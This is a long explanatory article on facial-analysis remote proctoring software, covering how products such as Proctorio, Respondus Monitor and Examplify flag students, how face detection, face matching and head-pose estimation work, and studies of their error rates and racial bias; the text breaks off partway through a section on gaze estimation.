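# Facial-analysis proctoring software: how it flags students for cheating and where it fails

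## What the software records and what a flag means

Remote proctoring means supervising students through their own webcam, microphone and screen while they take an exam outside an exam hall, usually at home. Often nobody watches live, and software analyses the webcam video instead. When the software finds no face, two faces, or a face turned away from the screen, it flags that part of the recording, which means marking it for someone to review. Some products also flag whole sessions.

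A flag records how the software interpreted an image. It does not establish whether the student cheated, and the larger vendors agree. Chico State, a Californian university, revised its *Proctorio Faculty FAQ* in September 2026. The FAQ answers "No" to the question of whether a flag means cheating, and says that ordinary behaviour, technical problems, the room or an accessibility need can all trigger one.

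A teacher or exam office chooses what the software records. Proctorio (2021), an Arizona company whose product runs as a browser extension, listed the options in a letter to six US senators who had asked about bias, accessibility and privacy. They include webcam video of the whole session, sound, the screen, the websites the student opens, a sweep of the room and a photo of an identity card. The program marks three kinds of event in the video: head movement that may mean the student is consulting something off the device, no face in the picture, and two faces at once.

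Respondus Monitor, a competing product that works with a locked-down browser, also records the webcam and screen. Many of its flags don't involve faces. They only log events such as a dropped internet connection, an unplugged webcam or an answered question, according to the product's privacy policy (Respondus, 2026). A list of twelve flags may therefore include only two based on image analysis.

The two products also differ in what students find out during the exam. Respondus Monitor can show an alert when it loses track of the student's face, the light is very poor, or the camera cuts off the bottom of the face. Proctorio's *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide* praises the company's software for not interfering during the exam, so a student may first hear of a flag when a teacher writes about it.

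### How widely universities use it

The first platforms appeared in 2008, according to *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?* (Coghlan, Miller and Paterson, 2020), which also cites a 2020 poll in which 54% of educational institutions used online proctoring. The pandemic had closed exam halls by then. Proctorio's *2020 Year in Review* (2021) reported ten times as many exams in April 2020 as in April 2019, and more than 20 million exams at more than 1,200 institutions. Vendors' counts need some caution, though. Two months before that review, Proctorio had told the senators it had "over 500" partner institutions, and a company blog post updated in June 2021 gave the number as 850 or more. The three figures may count different things.

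Since then, some universities have reduced their use of proctoring software and others have increased it. The University of Colorado Boulder adopted Proctorio in a hurry in 2020. According to CU Boulder's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment*, 34% of its students used the product in spring 2021 and 21% in fall 2023, and the university let the campus licence lapse in August 2024, though its business school kept the product for another year. Use has grown at Northern Illinois University, which counted 10,341 exam sessions with Respondus Monitor in spring 2023, 15,958 in spring 2024 and 21,668 in spring 2025. Boise State University's *Academic Testing Center sees continued growth and service improvements* (2025) reports that 16,677 exams used an automated service, ProctorU Record+, in the 2024–25 academic year, about half as many as the 33,247 that the centre supervised in person.

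Respondus reports the largest usage figures, but they are hard to date. In April 2026 it claimed on its product page 1,500 universities and tens of millions of exams "last year", but the same sentence was on its site in April 2024. In an undated checklist, Respondus gives a total of 50 million exams over 12 months. The company is still adding to the product. UCLA (2026) told its staff that Respondus Monitor has supported a second camera since 2 February 2026.

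### Live, recorded and automated proctoring

In live proctoring, a person watches the student over the webcam during the exam and can step in. In recorded proctoring, a person watches the video afterwards. In automated proctoring, software goes through the video and sets the flags. University College Dublin's guidance lists systems that use only AI, only a human proctor, or both.

Proctorio described four combinations of these forms to the senators. In the basic one, the software sets flags and the teacher reviews them after the exam. The other three cost extra: a company proctor watches throughout while the software runs in the background; the software notifies a proctor, who then "pops in" to the session; or company reviewers go through the recordings afterwards and pass on what seems worth the teacher's time. Only a small percentage of customers bought each extra.

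Universities tend to choose the form of proctoring based on the stakes of the exam. According to the University of Illinois' *ProctorU* page, the campus mostly uses the automated Record+, while some placement tests and graduate courses may use the two ProctorU services with live proctors. The University of Toronto's *Online Proctoring* guidance suggests that a high-stakes exam may need live invigilation, while recording and review would be enough for a mid-term.

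*A Systematic-Narrative Review of Online Proctoring Systems* (Heinrich, 2025) covers 33 systems, 24 of which had public descriptions detailed enough to classify. Of these, 21 set flags automatically. Three (HirePro, IRIS Invigilation and Proctorstone) seemed to go further by letting the software make decisions that affect the exam, such as refusing entry or ending the session. The actual number may be higher, because Heinrich relied on vendors' websites and did not test the systems, and most vendors did not specify how much autonomy their software has.

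For an accused student, the practical difference is that a live proctor's flag reflects a person's judgement, good or bad, while an automated flag involves no human judgement until somebody opens the recording, which may not happen. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish et al., 2024) cites one vendor's finding that people reviewed only about 10% of the videos its software had flagged. The vendor then stopped selling AI-only proctoring.

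### Four operations on a face

Face detection finds whether a picture contains a face, and where. Face recognition compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person. Proctorio explains both on its blog, along with a third operation it calls gaze detection, which it describes with the question "If there is a face in this picture, where is it looking?"

Engineers distinguish head-pose estimation from gaze estimation. Head-pose estimation calculates the direction of the head as three angles: yaw (left and right), pitch (up and down) and roll (tilt). Gaze estimation calculates where the eyes are looking, which also depends on how they move in their sockets. A student can face the screen while reading notes beside the keyboard, or turn her head towards the window while still looking at the question. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) describes software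 that tries to estimate gaze. It predicts a direction for each frame and plots the predictions as points on a chart, so that a human proctor doesn't have to watch the whole video.

One product may use several of these operations for different purposes. Respondus Monitor uses face detection to decide whether the student is present, according to the company's paper *Algorithm Fairness and Respondus Monitor Proctoring* (Klum and Smetters, 2022). It can also make a template of the facial features of the person who starts the exam and compare later faces with it, to detect whether someone else has taken over. Respondus says that the template is not linked to a name and does not remain on the student's computer after the exam, and that a university can turn the feature off. The feature is still face recognition as defined above, because it compares two faces.

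### What vendors say they track

When a teacher suspects a student of looking away, it matters a good deal to the student which operation produced the flag, but vendors' wording often doesn't make this clear.

Proctorio has described its product in several ways. In a set of answers to "misconceptions" from September 2020, Proctorio (2020) wrote that it uses gaze detection to see whether a test taker looks away from the screen for an extended period. Two pages later, in discussing students whose eyes move around a lot, it wrote that it "does not track eye movements". The letter of January 2021 mentions head movement and says the company's face detection algorithms find whether a face is present and "which direction it is looking". A month later, in a settings guide for exam administrators, Proctorio (2021) promised automatic analysis of the video "for head & eye movements". The guide put this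 under the heading of "facial-recognition", which the company had just told the senators it does not use. Proctorio's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as they stood in November 2026, again mention face and gaze detection, again rule out eye tracking, and say that the check for looking away "simply detects the presence of a face interacting with the exam window".

These statements allow at least three readings:

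- The software notices only that it has lost the face, as can happen when a head turns far enough to the side. The current answers point this way.
- It measures the direction of the head and calls the result gaze. This fits the letter to the senators best.
- It estimates where the eyes point. Only the administrators' guide clearly supports this.

The product may have changed between 2020 and 2026, but the readings have different consequences. If a student keeps her head still and glances down at a phone, the first two kinds of software would miss the glance, but the third might detect it. And if "looking away" only means that the software lost the face, bad light alone could trigger that flag, because the program can't tell a turned head from a face it failed to find.

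Customers' explanations of flags are also vague. In *Does Proctorio use facial recognition?*, the testing company ATI tells its candidates that looking away, leaving and the presence of other people all show up as the absence of a face for a set period. This explanation must be incomplete, because an absent face does not reveal a second person. *How to Ensure Secure Online Tests with Facial Recognition*, from the vendor YouTestMe, gives two different situations a single event label, "Face invisible or not looking into the camera". Respondus is definite about missing students but less so about those who turn away. Its privacy policy mentions detecting that a student has "turned away from their computer screen" but does not name the operation that detects this.

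Heinrich found only one vendor, Rosalyn, that described its analysis in enough detail for an educator to use. Anyone judging another vendor's flag for looking away will have to ask what the program measured, and how far or for how long the student had to turn to trigger a flag.

### From the camera to an accusation

Whatever the product, the route from image to accusation has roughly the same steps.

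1. **Find the face.** The software checks the video for a face, continuously or at intervals. YouTestMe's checks every ten seconds.
2. **Estimate direction.** Some products go on to calculate where the head or the eyes point.
3. **Apply a rule.** Respondus Monitor sets a flag when it has found no face "for a certain amount of time"; Klum and Smetters do not give the number of seconds.
4. **Add up a score.** Proctorio combines events into a "suspicion level", with weights that the exam administrator chooses and that start at zero. Respondus gives each session a review priority.
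5. **Review.** A teacher opens the recording, usually from a timeline with the flagged moments in colour, and watches.
6. **Decide.** The teacher or the institution drops the matter or makes an accusation.

An error at the first step carries into the later ones. If the software fails to detect a face in a dim room, the rule treats the gap as a missing student, the score rises, and the student moves up the teacher's list before anyone has seen the picture. Proctorio argued to the senators that its software makes no inaccurate determinations about cheating because it makes no determinations at all. That is fair for the last step, but it leaves open the accuracy of the first four, which determine whose recording the teacher opens and what the teacher expects to find there.

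### Two meanings of "false positive"

Klum and Smetters warn that the term "false positive" can mislead. To people who build face detectors, it means a face detected where there is none. Respondus Monitor looks for missing students, so its developers use the term for a student whom the software reports as missing while the student is in view. This happens when the software misses a face for long enough to trigger the rule. A teacher or an exam board will probably take the term to mean a false flag, which is a flag on a student who did not cheat. Missed faces and false flags can occur separately.

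| What happened when the software found no face | The student did not cheat | The student cheated |
|---|---|---|
| The student was in view | Missed face and false flag | Missed face, but no false flag |
| The student was out of view | No missed face, but a false flag | Neither error |

A student who ducks under the desk for a dropped pen belongs in the lower left cell, because the software detected the movement correctly but the student wasn't cheating.

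A product can therefore detect faces well and still flag many honest students. Klum and Smetters ran Respondus Monitor on 45,186 videos from a public collection in which paid participants answer casual questions, and counted 92 missed-face errors, about one in 500 videos. The company's 2025 models made 18 on the same videos. These error rates are low, but nobody in the videos was taking an exam, so nobody was cheating or looking down at scratch paper for a minute to work out an answer. The result therefore doesn't show what share of honest students get flagged, and a product could match it even if most of its flags were for people picking up pens. A detector that often loses a face for a moment, on the other hand, will cause few false flags if the software flags only long enough absences.

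Even a missed face is not always clearly an error. Klum and Smetters write that instructors generally want to know when a room is extremely dark or a face is mostly outside the frame, even when the software can still find the face. Some instructors would not call a flag on such a student an error.

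## Finding the face and checking whose it is

The earliest error that can cause a flag is a missed face, and some detectors miss faces more easily than others. According to Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight*, a blog post updated in October 2023, the company chose OpenCV, a free library of image-processing code, about ten years earlier. It wanted a lightweight way to run an older kind of detector, the Haar cascade, on the student's own computer. The Haar cascade is easier to follow by hand than newer detectors, which are mostly neural networks, and a reviewer can often see in the recording what made it miss a face.

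### How a Haar cascade works

*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) is the standard account of how software finds a face. The detector works on a grey picture, in which each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The program moves a window of 24 by 24 pixels across the picture and tests at each position whether the patch inside looks like a face. It then enlarges the window by a quarter and goes over the picture again, to catch faces closer to the camera.

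The test compares neighbouring rectangles by adding up the brightness of the pixels in each and subtracting one total from the other. Eyes usually look darker than cheeks, so a band across the eyes should have a lower total than a band of the same size just below it. The training procedure selected that comparison first, then one between the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Neither is strong evidence of a face on its own, since a striped shirt could pass the eye-and-cheek test.

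A single window allows about 160,000 such comparisons, and the pictures in Viola and Jones's test contained more than half a million windows each on average. To avoid adding up the same pixels again and again, the program first builds a table, the integral image. Each entry holds the total brightness of all the pixels above and to the left of one point. The total for any rectangle then takes four look-ups, one for each corner:

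total = bottom right − top right − bottom left + top left

The two subtractions remove everything above the rectangle and everything to its left. Both remove the area diagonally up and to the left, so the last term adds that area back. A large rectangle takes no longer to sum than a small one.

The training procedure, AdaBoost, chose 6,060 useful comparisons from 4,916 hand-marked faces and many more patches without faces. Each comparison has its own threshold and casts a weighted vote. The votes come in 38 stages, and the program rejects a window as soon as its total falls short of a stage's threshold. The first stage has only two comparisons but rejects about half of the non-faces. The program rejects an average window after eight comparisons, which explains how a desktop computer from around 2001 could search 15 small pictures a second.

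The design that makes the detector fast also requires a real face to pass all 38 stages. If a well-lit face had a 99.8% chance of passing each stage, and the stages were independent, which they aren't quite, it would pass all of them 93% of the time. If poor light lowered the chance to 97% per stage, the face would pass all of them only 31% of the time.

A developer can loosen the thresholds to detect more faces, but this also produces more false detections. On a test set with 507 faces, Viola and Jones's detector found 76.1% of them at a setting that produced 10 false detections, and 94.1% at one that produced 422. If a proctoring company loosens the thresholds to miss fewer students' faces, its software will also detect more faces in posters and patterned curtains, which may trigger the flag for a second person.

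### A worked example in dim light

In an invented example, a miniature window has 16 pixels. Four cover the eyes, four the cheeks, four the forehead, and four the background at the edge. In good light, the eye pixels have a brightness of 60, the cheek and forehead pixels 120, and the background pixels 100. The cheeks are 60 brighter than the eyes, so the window passes if the rule requires a difference of at least 40.

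If the light then drops to a quarter of its level, the brightness of the eyes falls to 15 and that of the cheeks to 30. The difference is only 15, so the window fails even though the student hasn't moved.

Viola and Jones corrected for this. Their detector in effect divides the difference by the standard deviation of the window, a measure of how widely its pixel values spread around their average. Even dimming shrinks the difference and the spread by the same factor, and the result stays the same. With this correction, suppose the threshold is 1.0:

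| Scene | Eyes | Cheeks | Difference | Spread of the whole window | Difference ÷ spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 60 | 120 | 60 | 24.5 | 2.4 | Pass |
| A quarter of the light everywhere | 15 | 30 | 15 | 6.1 | 2.4 | Pass |
| Same dim face, bright wall behind (200) | 15 | 30 | 15 | 76.0 | 0.2 | Fail |
| Same dim face and background, grainy picture | 15 | 30 | 15 | 16.2 | 0.9 | Fail |

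So dim light alone does less harm than the simple version of the example suggests. Problems start when something else in the window keeps the spread large while the face goes dark. A bright wall can do this, as can camera noise, the grain in dark webcam pictures (the last row assumes noise with a standard deviation of 15). In a real cascade, a window that fails a comparison loses one vote, which may or may not decide whether it passes the stage.

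The correction can't help in a very dark picture because too little variation in brightness is left. If the camera records a whole face at brightness values of 2 and 3, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) can't exceed 0.25. The version of the algorithm in *An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm* (Wang, 2014) skips every window with a variance below 1.

### What changes with a neural detector

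A neural face detector is trained on example pictures in which people have drawn boxes around the faces. The network adjusts its internal weights until its output matches those boxes. YOLO, a common type, divides the picture into a grid and predicts boxes and probabilities for all the cells in a single pass. If the training pictures include profiles, headscarves and dark rooms, the network can learn to handle them.

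OpenCV (2025) announced in a slide presentation that version 5 would move Haar detection out of the main library, and advised developers to use deep learning instead. The version 5.0 documentation, *Object Detection (xobjdetect module)*, lists the cascade among the contributed extras. The neural replacement, YuNet, is "both faster and more accurate", according to a copy of the project's migration guide on lab.trianta.dev. Old cascades still work for anyone who installs the extras, so a product may go on using one for years.

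Neural networks also aren't always more reliable. *FairDeFace* (2025) compares five detectors on several collections of faces. One neural detector, MTCNN, found nearly all the faces in every collection. Two others, RetinaFace and SSD, did almost as well on most collections, but in one called BFW, RetinaFace found only 28% of the faces and SSD found almost none. The OpenCV detector did better overall than either of them.

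Face detection also depends on the software's settings. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), a neural detector called SCRFD found no face in 14.9% of the images, and adding YuNet as a second detector reduced this to 3.4%. Another system failed on 22% of the images with its default minimum distance between the eyes, and on 3.3% after the researchers lowered that minimum. Most of the missed faces were small ones in CCTV images. A student who sits well back from the laptop could also have a face too small for the software to detect, and the teacher couldn't tell from the flag that this was the cause.

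### Why the software loses a visible face

Backlight is the classic cause, and the third row of the table shows why. Viola and Jones noticed the same failure with dark faces against light backgrounds. It is easy to recognise on a recording because the student's face is in shadow, with a window or lamp behind them.

Viola and Jones's detector usually failed when something hid the eyes, but it usually still found a face when the mouth was covered. So a hand on the chin should matter less than a hand across the brow. A cap may shade the eyes and reduce the contrast that the detector relies on. Headscarves probably cause trouble in another way, by changing or hiding the hairline and the outline of the cheeks and chin. Viola and Jones deliberately cropped their training faces loosely and thought that these features helped the detector.

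Posture can also prevent detection. Viola and Jones informally estimated that their detector could handle about 15 degrees of sideways tilt and 45 degrees of turn towards a profile. A student leaning her head on her hand can exceed 15 degrees of tilt. The detector can miss a face if the laptop lid is tilted so that the picture cuts off the chin, because no window inside the picture then contains the whole face.

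Dark skin reflects less light than pale skin. In the same dim room, a darker face has lower pixel values and less contrast between eyes and cheeks, but the same camera noise. The detector can then fail in light that would be enough for a paler student. A white wall behind the student makes this worse if the webcam sets its exposure for the whole picture. The detector may also fail more often on dark faces if its training pictures contained few of them.

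Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws*, written after the Dutch student Robin Pocornie complained of discrimination, concedes that face detection depends on lighting and that glare from glasses or a poor camera can make it fail. The company adds, correctly, that this is true for all users, whatever their skin colour, but the dispute is about whether some students need more light than others.

Many missed faces never become flags, because the rule requires the face to be gone for a minimum time. Suppose the software checks once a second and misses 5% of faces at random. In a two-hour exam, it would miss the student's face about 360 times. If a flag requires five misses in a row, a false flag would occur in roughly one exam in 450.

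Unlike those scattered misses, real ones often come in long runs. The minimum time filters out a sneeze or a hand passing over the eyes, which lasts only a second or two. But backlight, a headscarf, a badly tilted laptop lid or a dark room may interfere with detection for the whole exam, and the resulting runs of misses are long enough to pass the filter. The students still flagged after filtering are disproportionately those whose room, clothing or skin the detector handles badly. If a reviewer opens the recording at the flag and sees the student sitting there, the detector missed the face. A cluster of such flags over the exam suggests one of these lasting causes.

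### Satheesan's test of the OpenCV models

In 2021 Lucy Satheesan, a software researcher and a student at a college that used Proctorio, measured how often this kind of detector fails for different groups. Motherboard reported her findings in *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*. She found that the face-detection files in Proctorio's Chrome extension had the same names as files published by OpenCV. OpenCV supplies ready-trained cascades as files that a program loads by name, as Huamán demonstrates in *Cascade Classifier*. Satheesan also showed Motherboard that the extension's models and OpenCV's gave identical results on the same set of faces. A security researcher consulted by Motherboard recreated her analysis.

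She then ran the models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a public collection of photographs labelled by race, sex and age. The models found no face in 57% of the images labelled Black, 41% of those labelled Middle Eastern, 40% of white, 37% of East Asian, 35% of Southeast Asian or Indian, and 33% of Latinx. Even in the best group, they found only about two faces in three. The Verge's *Students of color are getting flagged to their teachers because testing software* (2021) put the best detection rate at under 75%.

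The high overall failure rate is probably due more to the photographs than to webcams, since teachers would have noticed if Proctorio had lost sight of 40% of white students in ordinary exams. The gap between groups is harder to dismiss, because in one picture the models found a white woman's face but not that of the Black woman beside her, who held nearly the same pose.

### Proctorio's reply

Proctorio answered in two blog posts that share the main title *Setting the Record Straight*. In one, the company objects that FairFace contains children, cartoons, photos of photos, people hiding their faces and partial side views, and that none of its pictures came from a webcam.

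It has a point, and independent researchers have made a related one. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) describes FairFace as tightly cropped, with one face per picture and no boxes marking where the faces are, and considers it unsuitable for assessing face detectors. Tight cropping would hurt a Haar cascade in particular, because the cascade is built to find faces with some hairline and chin around the features. But cropping alone explains only the high overall failure rate, not the differences between racial groups, unless the photographs of Black people were also harder in some other way.

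FairFace may also understate the problem for some students. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) applied a ten-step skin tone scale to widely used collections of faces, including FairFace, and found that none had a significant share of faces in the five darkest steps. A result for faces labeled "Black" in FairFace is therefore weak evidence of how well the software works for students with the darkest skin.

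In its post about OpenCV, Proctorio says that it ships OpenCV's default models alongside its own, that the tested files were outdated or planted as decoys, and that its own models were trained on webcam images balanced by perceived gender, skin tone and age. It concedes that the default models "might have bias in them", so the dispute is mostly about which model ran during the exams. In 2021 a Proctorio spokesperson said that the reports didn't capture the whole technology, but did not tell Motherboard whether the company had adapted OpenCV's models. Satheesan's figures are good evidence of how the default cascades perform on difficult photographs, but weak evidence of what Proctorio's students experienced in 2021, and they can't show how the product performs now.

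The company also relies on outside audits, which it says began in 2019 and "found no measurable bias" in its face-detection models. Elsewhere it reports "no significant bias", which could be a weaker result, because with few participants even a large difference between groups may not be statistically significant. The company told the senators in its letter that it had brought in BABL AI, a consultancy, to work on face detection and was starting an independent study of possible bias, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education.

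### What an outsider can check

Proctorio offers its audit reports to current and prospective partners, so a university can ask for them, but a student would normally need the university's help. To judge a claim that no bias was found, a reader needs to know how many people took part, how many of them had very dark skin, which cameras and lighting the auditors used, the miss rate for each group, and whether the auditors tested the version now in use.

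Because the detection runs on the student's device, the software the student installs must contain the models. A programmer can extract them, compare them with OpenCV's published files and run them on pictures, much as Satheesan did. But finding a file doesn't prove that the program uses it, and Proctorio says some files were there to mislead. The programmer would have to observe which model loads during a session.

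Vendors also differ in the data they publish. The videos in Respondus's own test are public, so other people can at least look at the same faces. A university that doesn't want to rely on anyone else's data could ask volunteers with different skin tones, glasses and head coverings to sit a mock exam at home, and count how often the software reports a missing face while the student is in view. A trial with 20 people won't measure small differences between groups, but it may expose a serious problem before students sit a real exam.

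A single disputed flag is simpler to check. The recording shows whether the student was there. If she was, and the university can repeat the conditions, turning on a lamp in front of her or closing a curtain behind her may show why the software missed her face.

### Face detection since then

Moussi and colleagues have since tested a neural detector, YOLOv5, on pictures in which they had labeled every face by perceived ethnicity and sex. They removed pictures with the blurriest, smallest or most hidden faces and made the test pictures similarly difficult across groups. They also left one ethnic group at a time out of the training data to see how this affected detection.

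When the training pictures included Black faces but left out Asian or Indian ones, the detector found about 86% of the Black faces in the test and 89% to 92% of the faces in each other group. When the training pictures included no Black faces, it found 83.5% of the Black faces in the test. Including Black faces in training therefore helped somewhat but did not close the gap. Male faces were slightly harder to find than female ones.

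The test behind these percentages was stricter than a proctoring rule would be. It counted a face as found only if the predicted box and the true one overlapped by at least half of the area the two boxes covered together, whereas a proctoring program may only need to know that somebody is there. One person assigned all the labels by appearance. Still, the result shows that switching from a Haar cascade to a neural network doesn't guarantee equal treatment. It can't be compared with Satheesan's 57% to measure progress, because the pictures are too different. Neither set of pictures comes from exams, but *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* looks at flags from real exams.

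### How software compares two faces

Some products also check whose face it is, either once before the exam or repeatedly during it. To do this, a neural network turns each face into a feature vector, which is a list of numbers. The model that Moussi and colleagues used to check their labels produces 128 of them. The network is trained so that two pictures of the same person tend to give more similar lists than pictures of different people, though no single number represents the nose or the eyes.

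To compare two lists, the program subtracts each number in one from its counterpart in the other, squares the differences, adds the squares and takes the square root. The result is the distance between the two faces. If this distance is below a threshold, the program reports a match.

This invented example uses three numbers instead of 128. A student's reference photo gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Ten minutes into the exam, her webcam image gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), a distance of 0.14 from the reference photo. After sunset, under a desk lamp, her image gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), a distance of 0.41. An image of her sister in the same chair would give (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a distance of 0.51.

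With a threshold of 0.40, the software rejects the sister but also rejects the student after dark. With 0.60, it accepts both of them. A threshold of 0.45 happens to accept the student, even after dark, and reject her sister. But if a harsher lamp raised the student's own distance to 0.55, any threshold that accepted her would also accept her sister.

The false non-match rate is the share of genuine pairs that the software rejects, and the false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that it accepts. For a given model and set of pictures, a stricter threshold raises the first and lowers the second, so either figure means little without the other. The false match rate also depends on which people are paired. A vendor that compares a young woman with an old man will report a misleadingly low rate. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) pairs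 people only within the same demographic group, because those pairs are the hardest for the services to tell apart.

### The face-matching model in Examplify

*Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) examined the face-matching model in Examplify, exam software then used by 99 of the 180 leading American law schools. Examplify compared the student with an existing photo before the exam and, if the institution chose, kept checking during it. The researchers identified the model as face-api.js, a pre-trained model that anyone could download. They tested it and four other freely available models on four collections of photographs, using each person's earliest picture as the reference and treating later ones as attempts to verify identity.

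Face-api.js rejected the right person in 11.47% of comparisons on average. This is a simple average of four results that differed widely. The table shows all four alongside the results for VGG-Face, another of the models.

| Collection | face-api.js: rejects the right person | face-api.js: accepts the wrong person | VGG-Face: rejects the right person | VGG-Face: accepts the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
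| MORPH-II | 0.66% | 21% | 4.1% | 78% |
| Multi-PIE | 9.2% | 19% | 1.9% | 83% |
| LFWA+ | 22% | 0.69% | 2.8% | 68% |
| VGGFace2 | 14% | 0.42% | 3.4% | 42% |

VGG-Face rejected few honest students, but it accepted between 42% and 83% of impostors, so it offers little security for the trouble it causes. Face-api.js was stricter on some datasets, where it rejected from one in seven to more than one in five of the right people.

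Burgess and colleagues report that using a recent reference photo made little difference, so a university could not fix the problem by collecting new ones. Facial expression also made little difference. Errors rose sharply as the lighting became less like that in the reference photo, as it does when an exam begins in daylight and ends after dark. Face-api.js worked well on heads turned up to about 60 degrees, an angle at which most of the other models failed for most people.

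### Why the racial gap changed direction

On the VGGFace2 dataset, face-api.js rejected the right person in 20% of comparisons for Black subjects and 13% for White subjects. On LFWA+, the two rates were nearly equal, at 23% and 22%. On MORPH-II, the rate was lower for Black subjects (0.57%) than for White subjects (1.1%).

Four of the five models rejected White subjects more often than Black subjects on MORPH-II, but four of the five rejected Black subjects more often on VGGFace2. Something about the photographs must therefore affect which group is rejected more.

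The collections differ in how their pictures were taken. MORPH-II consists of police booking photographs, which are fairly uniform. VGGFace2 consists of pictures from the web, with varied light, poses and cameras. If the Black people in a web collection appear more often in poor light, or in pictures taken further apart in time, the model will reject them more often for those reasons. Another collection can have the opposite imbalance.

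In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) measured how similar software rated two pictures of the same woman, and compared the scores of Caucasian and African American women. The brightness of the facial skin in the pictures accounted for a large part of the gap between the groups in their data. When they selected pictures so that the typical brightness was similar in both groups, the gap shrank by up to 46.8%. Matching the whole spread of brightness across the skin reduced it by up to 57.6%.

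The threshold also matters. On MORPH-II, face-api.js was so lenient that it accepted 21% of impostors and rejected hardly any genuine users of any race. The reversed gap there was half a percentage point, compared with seven points on VGGFace2. Depending on which result they quote, someone could call the software harsher on White people (MORPH-II) or more lenient toward them (VGGFace2). Neither figure predicts what will happen with a particular university's students and webcams. Burgess and colleagues' results are also several years old and don't show how the model that Examplify or any other product uses today performs.

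### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

More recent work again finds that the gap between groups depends on picture quality. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* reports negligible differences between groups on passport photos, for every system tested. On CCTV stills and video, false matches were two to three times as common as average for Indonesian, Afro-Caribbean, and South or Southeast Asian faces, and close to zero for European groups. The false match rate for women was 1.4 times the rate for men, and the rate for people aged 60 to 74 was twice the average. The group estimates are rough. For one system on video, the rate for Indonesian faces was 2.5 times the average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 3.7.

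A false match in an exam lets an impostor through, but an honest student has more to fear from a false non-match. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) is more informative about that error. The experiment used computer-generated faces and made the pictures progressively worse. False non-matches were generally more common for Asian and Black women. Turned heads and low resolution raised them for everybody, but more for women and for Black and Asian people. As the pictures got worse, the differences between groups grew for false non-matches and shrank for false matches.

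Webcam images usually fall between passport photos and CCTV stills in quality. An image from a good camera in daylight is close to a passport photo, while one from an old laptop in a dark bedroom may be closer to a CCTV still. A vendor therefore can't settle a complaint from a student with the old laptop by citing an accuracy figure measured on clean portraits.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, now covers how to report such differences. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), testers following it report differences and ratios in both error rates for each group, and don't have to reduce them to one fairness score. An exam board can ask a vendor for results in this form, measured on webcam pictures and at the threshold the product uses.

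## Estimating where the head points and the eyes look

After a program finds a face, it can estimate which way the head points or where the eyes look. The two estimates rely on different measurements and fail in different ways.

### From points on a face to three angles

Most head-pose methods start with facial landmarks, which are points such as the eye corners, the tip of the nose and the chin. A landmark program learns from photographs in which these points are already marked, then predicts their positions on a new face. *SeetaPsych v1.0* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that can place 280 landmarks. Such programs usually return a position for every landmark, including those hidden by a hand or hair, so some positions may be guesses.

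Roll, the sideways tilt of the head, is the easiest angle to calculate. It is the slope of a line through the two eyes, which Zeng and colleagues draw between the inner eye corners.

For yaw and pitch, the program needs a standard 3D head, which is a list of the same landmarks with average proportions. It turns this head by some trial angles, calculates where each landmark would appear in the picture, and measures how far those positions are from the landmarks on the student's face. Then it adjusts the angles until the total mismatch is as small as possible and uses the resulting angles as its estimate of the student's head pose.

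An invented example with three landmarks shows how this works. On the standard head, the outer eye corners are 90 mm apart and the nose tip is 30 mm in front of them, exactly in the middle. When the head turns, the nose tip moves sideways in the picture and the eye corners appear closer together:

nose shift ÷ distance between eye corners = (30 × sin yaw) ÷ (90 × cos yaw) = ⅓ × tan yaw

The ratio is 0.12 for a 20° turn. It stays about the same whether the student sits close to the camera or far away, so the program can estimate the angle from the ratio without knowing the distance.

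Suppose a student's nose tip sits 3 mm to the left of the middle of her face. When she faces the camera squarely, the ratio is 3 ÷ 90, or 0.033, and the program reports a turn of 5.7°. If she turns 20° to either side, the estimate is still off by about 5° in the same direction, so the error persists throughout the exam.

Unusual facial proportions also distort the pitch estimate. If the nose tip is 45 mm below the eyes on the standard head but 48 mm below them on the student, the best fit is a head tipped about 6° downwards, because tipping a head forward also lowers the nose in the picture. Real programs fit many landmarks at once, and the others usually reduce this error, so 6° shouldn't be taken as typical.

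### Comparing a student with her own average

Some neural networks predict the three angles directly from the image, without using the landmarks. Li, Xu and colleagues used one in an experimental proctoring system, described in *A Visual Analytics Approach to Facilitate the Proctoring of Online Exams* (2021). The system could not treat a single head pose as normal for everyone, because students put their webcams in different places.

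The system compares each student with herself. For both yaw and pitch, it subtracts the student's average angle over the recording from the measured angle, then divides the result by her standard deviation, which measures how much her head usually moves. If the answer is above 3 or below −3, the system labels the pose abnormal. It ignores roll because tilting the head sideways hardly changes where a person is looking.

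Subtracting the average removes most of a constant error, whether it comes from the camera or from the shape of the face. But it also makes the limit depend on how still the student sits. A turn of just over 6° counts as abnormal for a student whose standard deviation is 2°, while a restless student with a standard deviation of 8° would have to turn more than 24°. A student who spends half the exam reading notes beside the laptop also moves her average towards the notes, which makes the reading harder to detect.

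Li and colleagues chose the limit of 3 assuming that a student's head angles follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Even if they do, about 0.27% of readings for each angle would fall outside the limit. The system analyses six frames a second, so an hour of ordinary movement would produce about 58 abnormal readings per angle. Proctors can change the limit.

### Two ways to estimate gaze

A geometric method measures where the pupil or iris sits between the corners of the eye. If the corners stay still while the iris moves to one side, the eye has turned. *System and Method for Validating Honest Test Taking*, a US patent (Gleim, Caldwell and colleagues, 2022), describes a proctoring system that finds the face, locates the iris centres and eye corners, and converts their positions into a point on the screen.

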